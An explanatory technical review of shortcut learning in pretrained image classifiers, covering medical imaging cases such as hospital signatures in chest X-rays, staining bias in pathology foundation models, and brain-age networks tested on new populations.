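Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a case in which pretraining reduced reliance on a shortcut in biased data, which the rule implies it shouldn't do. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. On test photographs where colour was unrelated to the animal, the predictions of the network trained from scratch depended more on colour than on the true labels. The reverse was true of the version pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of dogs and cats.

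Lim and colleagues explain the difference by how easily each network can learn a labelling. They start from a quantity K for each pair of images, which measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output on the other:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ)

A labelling is easy to learn if images with the same label have a large K, because each example then helps with the others. For n images with labels gᵢ of 1 or −1, the availability of the labelling is

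A = Σᵢₖ gᵢ gₖ K(xᵢ, xₖ) / (n √(Σᵢₖ K(xᵢ, xₖ)²))

Suppose four images show a dark cat, a light cat, a dark dog and a light dog. K is 1 for an image with itself, 0.6 for two animals of the same colour, 0.2 for two of the same species, and 0 otherwise. The true labelling then has an availability of 0.25. The shortcut in Lim and colleagues' experiment was a labelling that counts only dark cats as cats. Its availability here is 0.42, so the network learns it more easily. If pretraining swaps the two values, making species 0.6 and colour 0.2, the true labelling's availability rises to 0.59 and the shortcut's stays at 0.42. Lim and colleagues measured the same reversal, with the shortcut labelling more available in the untrained network and the true labelling more available in the pretrained one.

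But the same kind of pretrained network followed shortcuts in two other datasets. One contains landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of its waterbirds are in front of water. The network recognised 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. In the other, CelebA, it recognised 83% of blond women and 40% of blond men. ImageNet includes dozens of bird classes, so pretraining on the right kind of object evidently isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have made backgrounds easy to learn.

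The dogs and cats are an exception to the rule, since the training data contain some light cats and dark dogs, which makes the shift in-support. The exception may be smaller than it seems, because pretraining probably also made the network better at telling dogs from cats in general. Lim and colleagues didn't measure effective robustness, so their comparison doesn't show whether the pretrained network lies above the line for networks trained from scratch.

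When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of training images their class's tint instead of half, leaving few counterexamples, the pretrained networks did gain some effective robustness. They suggest that a shift with so few counterexamples is close to out-of-support, and that pretraining helps a network learn more from the few it has. They cite similar findings for language models by Tu and colleagues.

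This also fits the linear result behind the rule, because a few light cats cover only a few directions, and a new light cat can differ from them in many others. "In-support" describes any example that could appear in the data, but fine-tuning uses only the examples that were actually collected. The rule is most reliable when counterexamples are plentiful, and least reliable when they are rare and pretraining has already made the intended feature easy to learn. The age network meets the second condition if its features make dementia easier to learn than a scanner's mark, which Tan and colleagues didn't measure.

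Another test on CelebA comes closer to the original rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares a standard network with a generative classifier, which learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image. Pretraining the standard network on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images improved it but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness to a generative classifier trained from scratch. This preliminary comparison suggests that for biased data the training method can matter more than pretraining.

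### Photographs or medical images as the source

Pretraining on a source other than ImageNet might protect a medical classifier better. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on each to find lung masses in 500 CT images, adding a small tag to some of the images that showed a mass. In a second version, they instead removed fine noise from those images, a change too subtle for a person to notice. For the test, they reversed the link by altering only the images without a mass.

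On test images with the same link as in training, the two sources gave similar AUCs. On the reversed test, performance collapsed as the link in the training data grew stronger:

| Planted cue | Source | AUC on the reversed test, weakest link | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Noise removal | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Noise removal | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

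An AUC of 0.02 means that nearly every tagged image without a mass scored higher than nearly every image with a mass. RadImageNet protected against the noise cue, but with the tag it improved a very bad result without making it good.

Training from scratch was no safer than pretraining. On the CT images, where the labels were balanced, the network trained from scratch deteriorated about as much as the one pretrained on ImageNet. On a set of chest X-rays, it seemed unaffected by the cues only because it called nearly every image healthy, which was the more common label.

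RadImageNet's advantage is consistent with the rule, even though the training data were biased and pretraining helped. Juodelyte and colleagues added the tag only to images with a mass, so the training data contained no tagged images without a mass. The reversed test is therefore out-of-support, and what the network keeps from pretraining can help or hurt. The researchers suspect that letters are useful for recognising some ImageNet classes, such as keyboards, while tags in RadImageNet aren't consistently associated with any diagnosis.

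The advantage was smaller but still statistically significant with a natural cue, when the researchers linked patients' gender with a partly collapsed lung in chest X-rays. It disappeared when they added noise to chest X-rays, and both networks relied heavily on the noise. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and noise in CT images forms streaks instead of independent grains. A medical source may therefore protect only against artefacts of the kinds of imaging it includes.

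### Sensitivity to fine detail

Noise and noise removal both change an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while low frequencies carry broad shading. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, examined whether a network's response to these frequencies explains which artefacts it picks up. For each image, they mapped how much the network's error would change with each pixel, then broke the map down by frequency and added up the strength at each frequency over all directions.

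The network pretrained on ImageNet responded most to middle and high frequencies, and the one pretrained on RadImageNet to low ones. Both then trained on 375 images, either CT scans of the lung or MRI scans of the knee. Their peak responses moved towards higher frequencies, but each network's overall pattern still resembled its original one. The artefacts lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies, and the ImageNet network relied on them more.

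To test whether this correlation was causal, Lu and colleagues changed the source images. They flattened the frequencies in RadImageNet so that fine detail carried as much weight as broad shading. The network pretrained on these images became sensitive to high frequencies and learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. They also removed the fine detail from ImageNet, and a network pretrained on those images resisted the artefacts at least as well as the original RadImageNet network.

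The first change is good evidence that the source images affect which shortcuts a network learns later. The second is less clear, because removing fine detail from the images forced the researchers to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three, which could also have changed the features. Many diseases show up as small changes in texture, so a network that can't respond to an artefact's frequencies may also miss a disease at the same frequencies.

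Comparisons between ImageNet and RadImageNet can't show that medical content itself protects against changes in the data. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) notes that the two collections also differ in colour, number of classes and image diversity, since RadImageNet's images come from a limited number of patients. In *Source Matters*, the RadImageNet networks also trained for about twice as long on average as the ImageNet networks (141 passes through the data versus 72).

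Someone who chose a source by ordinary test performance would miss these differences. In *From Cats to CTs*, Juodelyte (2024) found that networks pretrained on natural and medical images perform similarly but have different representations, and that fine-tuning makes those representations more different. Existing scores for predicting which source will transfer best did poorly on medical images. The age network could have learned to respond to artefacts in the brain scans it was trained on, even though scans seem the safer source.

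### Larger pretrained models

The RadImageNet experiments used moderately sized convolutional networks and two-dimensional images. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes pretraining on a much larger scale with three-dimensional radiology scans. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on another with different hospitals, scanners, scanning protocols and patients. The pretrained models clearly outperformed models trained from scratch on the second dataset. A convolutional version performed best there, while a transformer version lost a smaller share of its original performance. The next-best foundation model, Merlin, scored 70.5 out of 100 on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the region a model marks and the correct one.

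This is what the rule predicts if scans from a new hospital are unfamiliar inputs. But so many things changed between the datasets that we can't tell from the results which changes pretraining helped with. Higher accuracy on the second dataset also doesn't establish effective robustness, although the transformer's smaller loss is some evidence of it.

The risk of learning a shortcut also depends on the task. A hospital's signature is little help in outlining an organ, because knowing where a scan comes from doesn't reveal where the organ ends. In diagnosis, the signature can predict the label, as it did for the pneumonia classifier. The gains in *nnFoundation* are therefore encouraging for outlining organs on a new scanner, but they are weaker evidence that a pretrained classifier will diagnose dementia correctly on one.

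## Do pretrained medical models recognise the hospital instead of the disease?

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example of shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this was transfer learning, but the network could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia only from the X-rays.

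### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Zech and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A rule that ignores the lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore do well. Its AUC is

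AUC = (1 + a − b)/2

where a is the share of images with pneumonia that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the same share for images without pneumonia. Here a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

They trained one classifier on each of the two large collections and one on both:

| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at the NIH | AUC in Indiana |
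|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, far higher than at either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital can't help rank patients within one hospital, but it helps a great deal in the pooled data, because about 73% of the pairs that the AUC counts consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. To reach 0.931, the classifier must have ranked at least 98% of those pairs correctly. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

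This doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier relied on recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were also older and sicker. For instance, 46% of their images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at the NIH. The classifier may have ranked patients partly by such signs.

Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. Each set included 10,000 patients per hospital, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test images (p = 0.88). When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the classifier did better on the pooled images but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that it relied on something that distinguishes the two hospitals, whether a mark left by the equipment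 or a trait of the patients. However, the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Developers of early COVID-19 classifiers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in publications, and used the NIH images as negatives. Their classifier lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A classifier trained on the Spanish images also did well on similar images and poorly on the first dataset, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region.

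A loss like this can have several causes, so DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images directly. X-rays carry letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. Giving an image the letters typical of the COVID-19 source raised its predicted odds of COVID-19, and giving it letters from the other source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Swapping the letters left the lungs unchanged, so the experiment shows that the model relied on the letters.

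Pretraining neither caused nor prevented the problem. The loss was no smaller when the researchers trained a new head on frozen ImageNet features or trained a smaller network from random weights. The link between source and disease came from the target data. But the result with frozen features shows that a network pretrained on everyday photographs already had features that let a new head use this link.

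DeGrave and colleagues add that external validation can miss a shortcut. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both collections, so a classifier that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy in Spain. Testing on outside data would still have exposed much of the problem.

### How a laboratory marks a tissue slide

Researchers have measured the influence of the hospital most thoroughly in pathology foundation models, which analyse microscope images of tissue. To make these images, a laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices, stains them, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans them. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) names tissue processing, the staining chemicals and the scanner as sources of non-biological variation. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining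 variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) calls sensitivity to staining a major barrier to using such models in practice.

The differences are sometimes easy to see. Camelyon is a collection of lymph node slides from two hospitals, and sample images in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) show that one hospital's tissue is markedly more purple than the other's.

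Most of these models learn from small patches of slides without diagnoses. A common method trains the network to produce similar features for two altered views of the same patch. Both views share a tint, which helps the network match them unless the alterations remove it. This kind of pretraining does not favour cell shape over dye colour.

### Two robustness indices

To find out which of the two matters more in a model's features, researchers look at each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, added up the counts over all patches and calculated

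2025 index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in 2026, uses the name "robustness index" for a different calculation. It leaves out neighbours that share both the biology and the hospital, or neither, because they can't show which of the two brought the patches together. What remains is

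PathoROB index = A / (A + B)

where A counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and B counts neighbours with different biology from the same hospital. Suppose the 50 neighbours of a patch are as follows:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 25 | 5 |
| Other cancer type | 15 | 5 |

The 2025 index is (25 + 5)/(25 + 15) = 0.75, and the PathoROB index is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. The 2025 index has no upper limit, and values above 1 mean that biology outweighs the hospital. The PathoROB index lies between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 mean the same. A score of 0.75 would therefore be poor on the 2025 index but fairly good on the PathoROB index.

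Both indices measure how strongly the features encode the hospital compared with the biology. Neither involves a diagnosis, so they can't show on their own that a classifier relies on the hospital.

### What the models encode

De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five hospitals. The 2025 index ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. Even 1.2 is close to the score of 1 that features with no information would get, because two patches picked at random from this dataset share a cancer type 21% of the time and a hospital 21% of the time.

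A linear classifier trained on the features identified the hospital correctly for 93% to 99% of patches, depending on the model, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%. The models that scored highest on cancer type also scored highest on hospital. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether the accuracy for cancer type would hold at new hospitals, but they did not test this.

To find where errors came from, they classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, for breast and colon cancer, looked at the neighbours of the wrong type. Both types had images from all five hospitals, so if hospitals didn't matter, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch.

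This result shows that at least this simple classifier relies on the hospital, since the neighbours alone decide its answer. A trained head could give little weight to features that encode the hospital. De Jong and colleagues found that a linear head more often misclassified the patches that the vote often misclassified because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence that the head relied on the hospital too, because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

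PathoROB extended the measurements to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the benchmark, states that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), written before the final version of PathoROB appeared, gives PathoROB's index values as 0.463 to 0.877. The hospital slightly outweighed the biology at the lowest value, while biology clearly dominated at the highest, although about one in eight of the neighbours that the index counts still shared the hospital and not the biology.

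Models pretrained on more data tended to have a higher index, with a correlation of 0.692. These models often also differ in size and training method, so the correlation doesn't show that more data would make a given model more robust. According to BIFOLD, the best results came from larger models with more diverse data and from models that also learned from text. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the index for every model it covers.

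### A margin for every image

An average can hide patches for which the hospital matters far more than the biology. The PathoROB index also leaves out many patches, because a patch counts only if its nearest neighbours include at least one of the two informative kinds. Grisi and colleagues found that 10% to 46% of Camelyon patches counted, depending on the model, when they used 11 neighbours per patch. Two models could therefore get their scores from largely different patches.

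In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues proposed a measure that gives every patch a score. It searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of each informative kind and compares their average distances:

margin = (D_hospital − D_biology) / (D_hospital + D_biology)

D_biology is a patch's average distance to patches from another hospital with the same biology, and D_hospital is its average distance to patches from the same hospital with different biology. If D_biology is 0.2 and D_hospital is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the values are swapped, the margin is −0.2, and the patch is closer on average to patches from its own hospital with different biology than to patches from another hospital with the same biology.

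The researchers applied the margin to 20 pathology models and to one model pretrained only on everyday photographs. The table shows some of their results on Camelyon, where the biological question is whether a patch contains tumour. The accuracies come from a vote among nearest neighbours.

| Model | Slides used in pretraining | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
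|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 23% |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs only) | none | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

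No model was robust for every patch. Thirteen of the 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but the average among the worst tenth of patches was negative for all 20. The same was true on two other PathoROB datasets, one covering four cancer types and the other six kinds of tissue from the oesophagus, although the medians there were higher.

A test of tumour recognition would hardly reveal these differences, because CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumour equally well but are at opposite ends of the range. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the gap between them either, since Hibou-L learned from almost fifty times as many slides as CONCH.

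CONCH learned from images with captions. According to the researchers' notes, the developers of a related model, CONCHv1.5, started from UNI's weights and continued training with 1.26 million captioned images, which allows a closer comparison with UNI. CONCHv1.5's median margin was 0.19, compared with UNI's −0.03, and accuracy in identifying the hospital fell from 99.9% to 91.3%. Captions are more likely to describe the tissue than the stain, which may be why training with them helps, but other details of the training also changed.

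The photograph model is a useful control because it had presumably never learned to distinguish laboratories, yet its features identified the hospital with 91% accuracy. Glocker and colleagues similarly found that race could be predicted from the features of networks that had not been trained on X-rays. Pretraining on tissue made tumours easier to recognise, but it usually made the hospital easier to recognise too. Eleven of the 20 pathology models had a lower median margin than the photograph model.

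Like the indices, the margins describe what a model encodes. They also require a hospital label for every image. Because that label covers everything that differs between hospitals, from the scanner to the patients, a negative margin can't show which difference is responsible.

### Tying the hospital to the diagnosis

PathoROB tests whether a trained head would use the hospital by deliberately linking hospital and diagnosis in the training data. The experiment trains a linear head on a frozen model's features, and repeats this with training sets in which the link becomes stronger step by step. Only the combinations of hospital and diagnosis change between training sets, while the total number of images, the number from each hospital and the number with each diagnosis stay the same.

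Grisi and colleagues ran this experiment on the same 20 models, and also on four models that represent a whole slide at once. For the whole-slide models, they used prostate biopsies from two hospitals and 400 slides for training and validation. With two equally common diagnoses and two equally large hospitals, the strength of the link is

V = 2q − 1

where q is the share of cancers that come from the first hospital. Three of the eleven steps show how the training data change:

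| Strength of the link, V | Cancer, hospital 1 | Cancer, hospital 2 | Benign, hospital 1 | Benign, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The test images are balanced at every step, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the diagnosis. If a head does worse on them as V rises, it must be relying on features that distinguish the hospitals. The experiment therefore measures reliance, which an index does not.

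Grisi and colleagues report the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the model's original accuracy above chance. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 is a loss of about a third, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a total loss. Averaged over all strengths of the link between hospital and disease, the four whole-slide models lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy on slides from the two training hospitals.

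BIFOLD describes one such error. A classification head had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently classified a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

The experiment also shows that the indices and margins are worth measuring, even though they describe only encoding. Among the 20 patch models, those with a higher median margin lost less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets), so a developer can get some idea of the risk before training a head. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, where a head can also fail for reasons unrelated to the planted link.

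The margin predicted accuracy loss less reliably for the whole-slide models. MOOZY lost the least accuracy despite a slightly negative median margin, while PRISM, the only one with a positive median, lost 7.8%. MOOZY may have benefited from pretraining on data that included the public collection these biopsies came from.

In this experiment, the features are frozen and only the head's training data change from step to step. Pretraining supplies features that make the hospital easy to recognise, and the target data determine whether using those features helps the head predict the label. In bias transfer, by contrast, the pretrained model already links the cue to the label. Tan and colleagues' matching within each scanner model corresponds to V = 0 for the scanner, so a scanner's mark would not have helped their heads predict dementia, even if the age network encoded it.

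### When encoding does little harm

A model can encode the source of an image strongly and still do comparatively well on new images. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate tissue, using nine slides from nine patients. The features of HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, identified the slide with 90% accuracy, the highest of the seven. But it was also the most accurate at grading slides left out of training, at 59.7%. Images with similar features came from the same slide least often in Virchow2, yet its accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%, level with the worst. The ranking is uncertain with only nine slides, but a model evidently needs good features for the disease as well as weak ones for the source.

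Controlled changes to the stain or scanner can also harm performance less than the models' strong encoding of hospitals might suggest. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports that three of seven models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were encouragingly robust in experiments on soft tissue tumours. They did particularly well when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

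Models can also lose accuracy on new images for reasons other than a change of hospital. All nine of Ebbert and Della Corte's slides came from one hospital, but every model was 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a new slide than on new patches from slides it had trained on. Each slide came from a different patient, so differences between patients may account for part of this loss.

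## How far does performance hold when the people are different?

A classifier's positive results become less reliable where a disease is rarer, even if it relies on no shortcut. The classifier in the earlier example flags 90% of people with dementia and 10% of people without it, so its sensitivity is 0.9, and so is its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. If a share p of the people tested have the disease, the share of positive results that are right is

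0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 people. The 61% and 14% rows use the shares of people with dementia in Tan and colleagues' Singapore and Australian cohorts before matching.

| Share with the disease | Flagged, with the disease | Flagged, without it | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 549 | 39 | 93% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 14% | 126 | 86 | 59% |
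| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The AUC is the same in every row, so a hospital that checks only the AUC would miss the change. If the classifier gives well-calibrated probabilities and only the frequency of the disease has changed, the hospital can correct them without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the training data)

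Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of patients and healthy people gives someone a 0.8 probability of disease, which is odds of 4. In a clinic where one person in ten has the disease, the odds of disease are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9 and the probability is 0.31.

This correction assumes that sick people in the new population resemble those in the training data. They may not, because some hospitals see patients at an earlier stage. If a classifier detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 88% where 80% of cases are severe but 67% where 20% are. A lower score at a new hospital therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

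### Brain age in an Indian cohort

Testing age networks only on healthy people avoids the problem of disease frequency, but the mix of ages can still change. *Semi-supervised Deep Transfer for Regression without Domain Alignment* adapted an age network from UK Biobank to 188 people in India, who were on average 13 years older. The researchers trained on three quarters of the cohort, about 141 people, and tested on the rest, rotating the groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight than an ordinary average does.

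| Method | People with a known age in training | Error in years | Correlation with actual age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average age for everyone | about 141 | 7.91 | none |
| Fine-tuning | about 141 | 6.14 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | about 28 | 7.41 | 0.41 |
| CRAFT, the researchers' own method | about 28, plus scans without ages | 7.14 | 0.51 |

Fine-tuning on everyone reduced the squared error by about 40% compared with predicting the average age (1 − (6.14/7.91)² ≈ 0.40). With 28 known ages, the reduction was 12%, or 19% with CRAFT. The Indian labels were evidently still needed after pretraining on 14,503 people. These figures compare adapted networks, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost from the change of population alone.

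CRAFT also learns from scans without known ages by assigning each one the provisional age that scores highest. To score an age, it divides how well that age fits the network's prediction for the scan by the total fit for that age across all scans, then multiplies by how common the age should be. Suppose the fit is 0.5 for age 60 and 0.4 for age 70, the totals are 50 and 20, and both ages should be equally common. The scores are proportional to 0.5/50 = 0.01 and 0.4/20 = 0.02, so CRAFT assigns 70. This corrects for the network's tendency to predict ages typical of its original, younger population.

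The two cohorts differ in age, scanner and country at once, so the errors can't be attributed to any one of these. But the researchers tested age composition separately. They removed 80% of the people above the average age from the Indian training data and kept the ages of 40% of those who remained. The test data still had the original mix of ages. Fine-tuning then had an error of 8.40 years, no better than the 8.38 years from always predicting the training data's average age.

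If about half of the people were above the average age, this training set still had around 34 known ages, more than the 28 that had given an error of 7.41. The lack of older people therefore probably raised the error more than the shortage of known ages did. CRAFT reduced the error to 7.98, but the researchers had given it the correct distribution of ages, which a hospital would need to know in advance.

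### An Australian cohort with similar scans

Kan, Jones and Oishi (2025), in *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, came closer to changing only the people. They trained networks to predict age in healthy North Americans aged 42 to 95, then tested them, without adapting them, on healthy Australians aged 60 to 92. The Australian study used scanning protocols similar to those of ADNI, one of the two training datasets. The errors below are average absolute errors.

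| Network | Error in North America | Error in Australia | Correlation in North America | Correlation in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMAP-BrainAge | 3.65 years | 3.54 years | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ResNet on the whole scan | 3.61 | 3.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer | 3.63 | 3.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Global-local transformer | 3.87 | 4.48 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The errors changed little for most of the networks, but every correlation fell. A narrower spread of ages can cause this even if the predictions are just as good. If a network's errors are unrelated to its predictions, then

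correlation² = 1 − (root-mean-square error / standard deviation of age)²

With an error of 4.5 years, the correlation is 0.83 when the standard deviation of ages is 8 years and 0.77 when it is 7 years. The narrower spread also makes it easier to get a low error by predicting close to the average. Researchers who compare age networks across countries therefore also need to report the error from predicting the average age in each country.

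Kan and colleagues credit part of their network's stability to a component from a model pretrained on 52 datasets of robots' movements and camera images. They argue that the variety of this data made it more robust. The comparison doesn't isolate that component, because their network also used different inputs from the other three. It took central slabs of the scan from three directions and the volumes of 280 brain regions. When they gave the same inputs to a ResNet without the robot pretraining, its error also fell slightly in Australia, from 4.05 to 3.98 years, so the choice of inputs could explain the stability.

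Good results in Australia suggest that a network can transfer between similar research cohorts, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work in a hospital with older scanners or in a population that differs more from the North American one.

### New scanning sites in OpenBHB

The OpenBHB benchmark tests networks that estimate age from brain MRI scans at sites not in their training data. Its public training data contain 3,984 scans, each of a different healthy person, from ten collections. Its organisers keep two test sets private, one from the training sites and one from other sites. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained only on OpenBHB with networks trained on 10,590 scans merged from OpenBHB and three other datasets.

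Some networks were trained in the standard way, by reducing the error in predicted age. Others were trained with a contrastive method, which makes two people's features more similar the closer the people are in age. A simple classifier was then trained to identify the scanning site from each network's features.

| Training data | Method | Error at known sites | Error at new sites | Accuracy in identifying the site |
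|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBHB | Standard | 2.67 years | 4.18 years | 6.7% |
| OpenBHB | Contrastive | 2.55 | 3.76 | 5.1% |
| Four datasets | Standard | 2.42 | 2.43 | 9.3% |
| Four datasets | Contrastive | 2.71 | 2.25 | 5.4% |

The standard network had an error 1.5 years higher at new sites when it was trained only on OpenBHB. Training on more data removed this gap, even though the features then encoded the site more strongly. As with the prostate slides, a model can encode the source of its images more strongly without performing worse on new images.

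The benchmark penalises networks for encoding the site. It multiplies the age error at new sites by the accuracy of predicting site from the representation (as a fraction) raised to the power of 0.3, so lower scores are better. After training on four datasets, the standard network scored 1.19 and the contrastive one 0.93. Their errors at new sites differed by only 0.18 years, so most of the difference in score comes from site accuracy. A hospital that cares only about predicting age would have less reason to prefer the contrastive network.

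The merged data varied more in age as well as in scanners. The average age was 25 in OpenBHB, compared with 76 in ADNI and 68 in OASIS-3, two of the added datasets. If the test at new sites included many older people, some of the improvement could have come from adding scans of people their age. Barbano and colleagues don't say whether any of the added scans came from the sites in that test. They note that the racial and ethnic diversity of their data is limited, so features that don't depend on the scanning site may still work less well for other populations.

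A network with a low age error at new sites can still detect disease better in one dataset than in another. The standard network's brain age gap separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUC of 0.81 in ADNI but 0.72 in OASIS-3.

### When the training data link a diagnosis to age or sex

The brain-age tests above measure how accuracy changes, but not which cues the networks use. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, controlled one cue at a time, using data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. They first confirmed that a network could detect the cues from an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more, and 0.72 for an age of 63 or more.

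They then chose training patients so that one of these traits matched heart failure perfectly. In the age version, for example, everyone with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone without it was younger. In the test group of 111 patients, heart failure was unrelated to the traits. A network that had learned only to recognise older patients would therefore have an AUC of about 0.5.

The researchers tried to fix this by pretraining on data without the link. All their networks started from ImageNet, and some continued training on two large public collections of chest X-rays. The last version also learned to diagnose pneumonia in patients from the same hospital, in whom the trait was unrelated to pneumonia. The table shows the AUC for heart failure on the test group.

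| Trait linked to heart failure | All layers fine-tuned, from ImageNet | All layers fine-tuned, from chest X-rays | New head on chest X-ray features | New head on pneumonia features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

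Training a new head on the pneumonia features gave the best or tied-for-best result for every trait. The row for race is the least reliable, because only about 1% of the 679 training patients in that version had heart failure. The test group was also small. For age, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.54 to 0.77 for fine-tuning from ImageNet and 0.73 to 0.92 for the pneumonia features.

Freezing the features had the opposite effect in the yellow square experiments, where it preserved a shortcut from the source data. Here the misleading link was in the target data, and freezing kept the network from building new features to use it. The new head could still use whatever the features already encoded, evidently including the patient's sex. With the pneumonia features, the network's heart failure scores distinguished women from men (AUC 0.84) better than they distinguished patients with heart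 failure from those without it (AUC 0.73).

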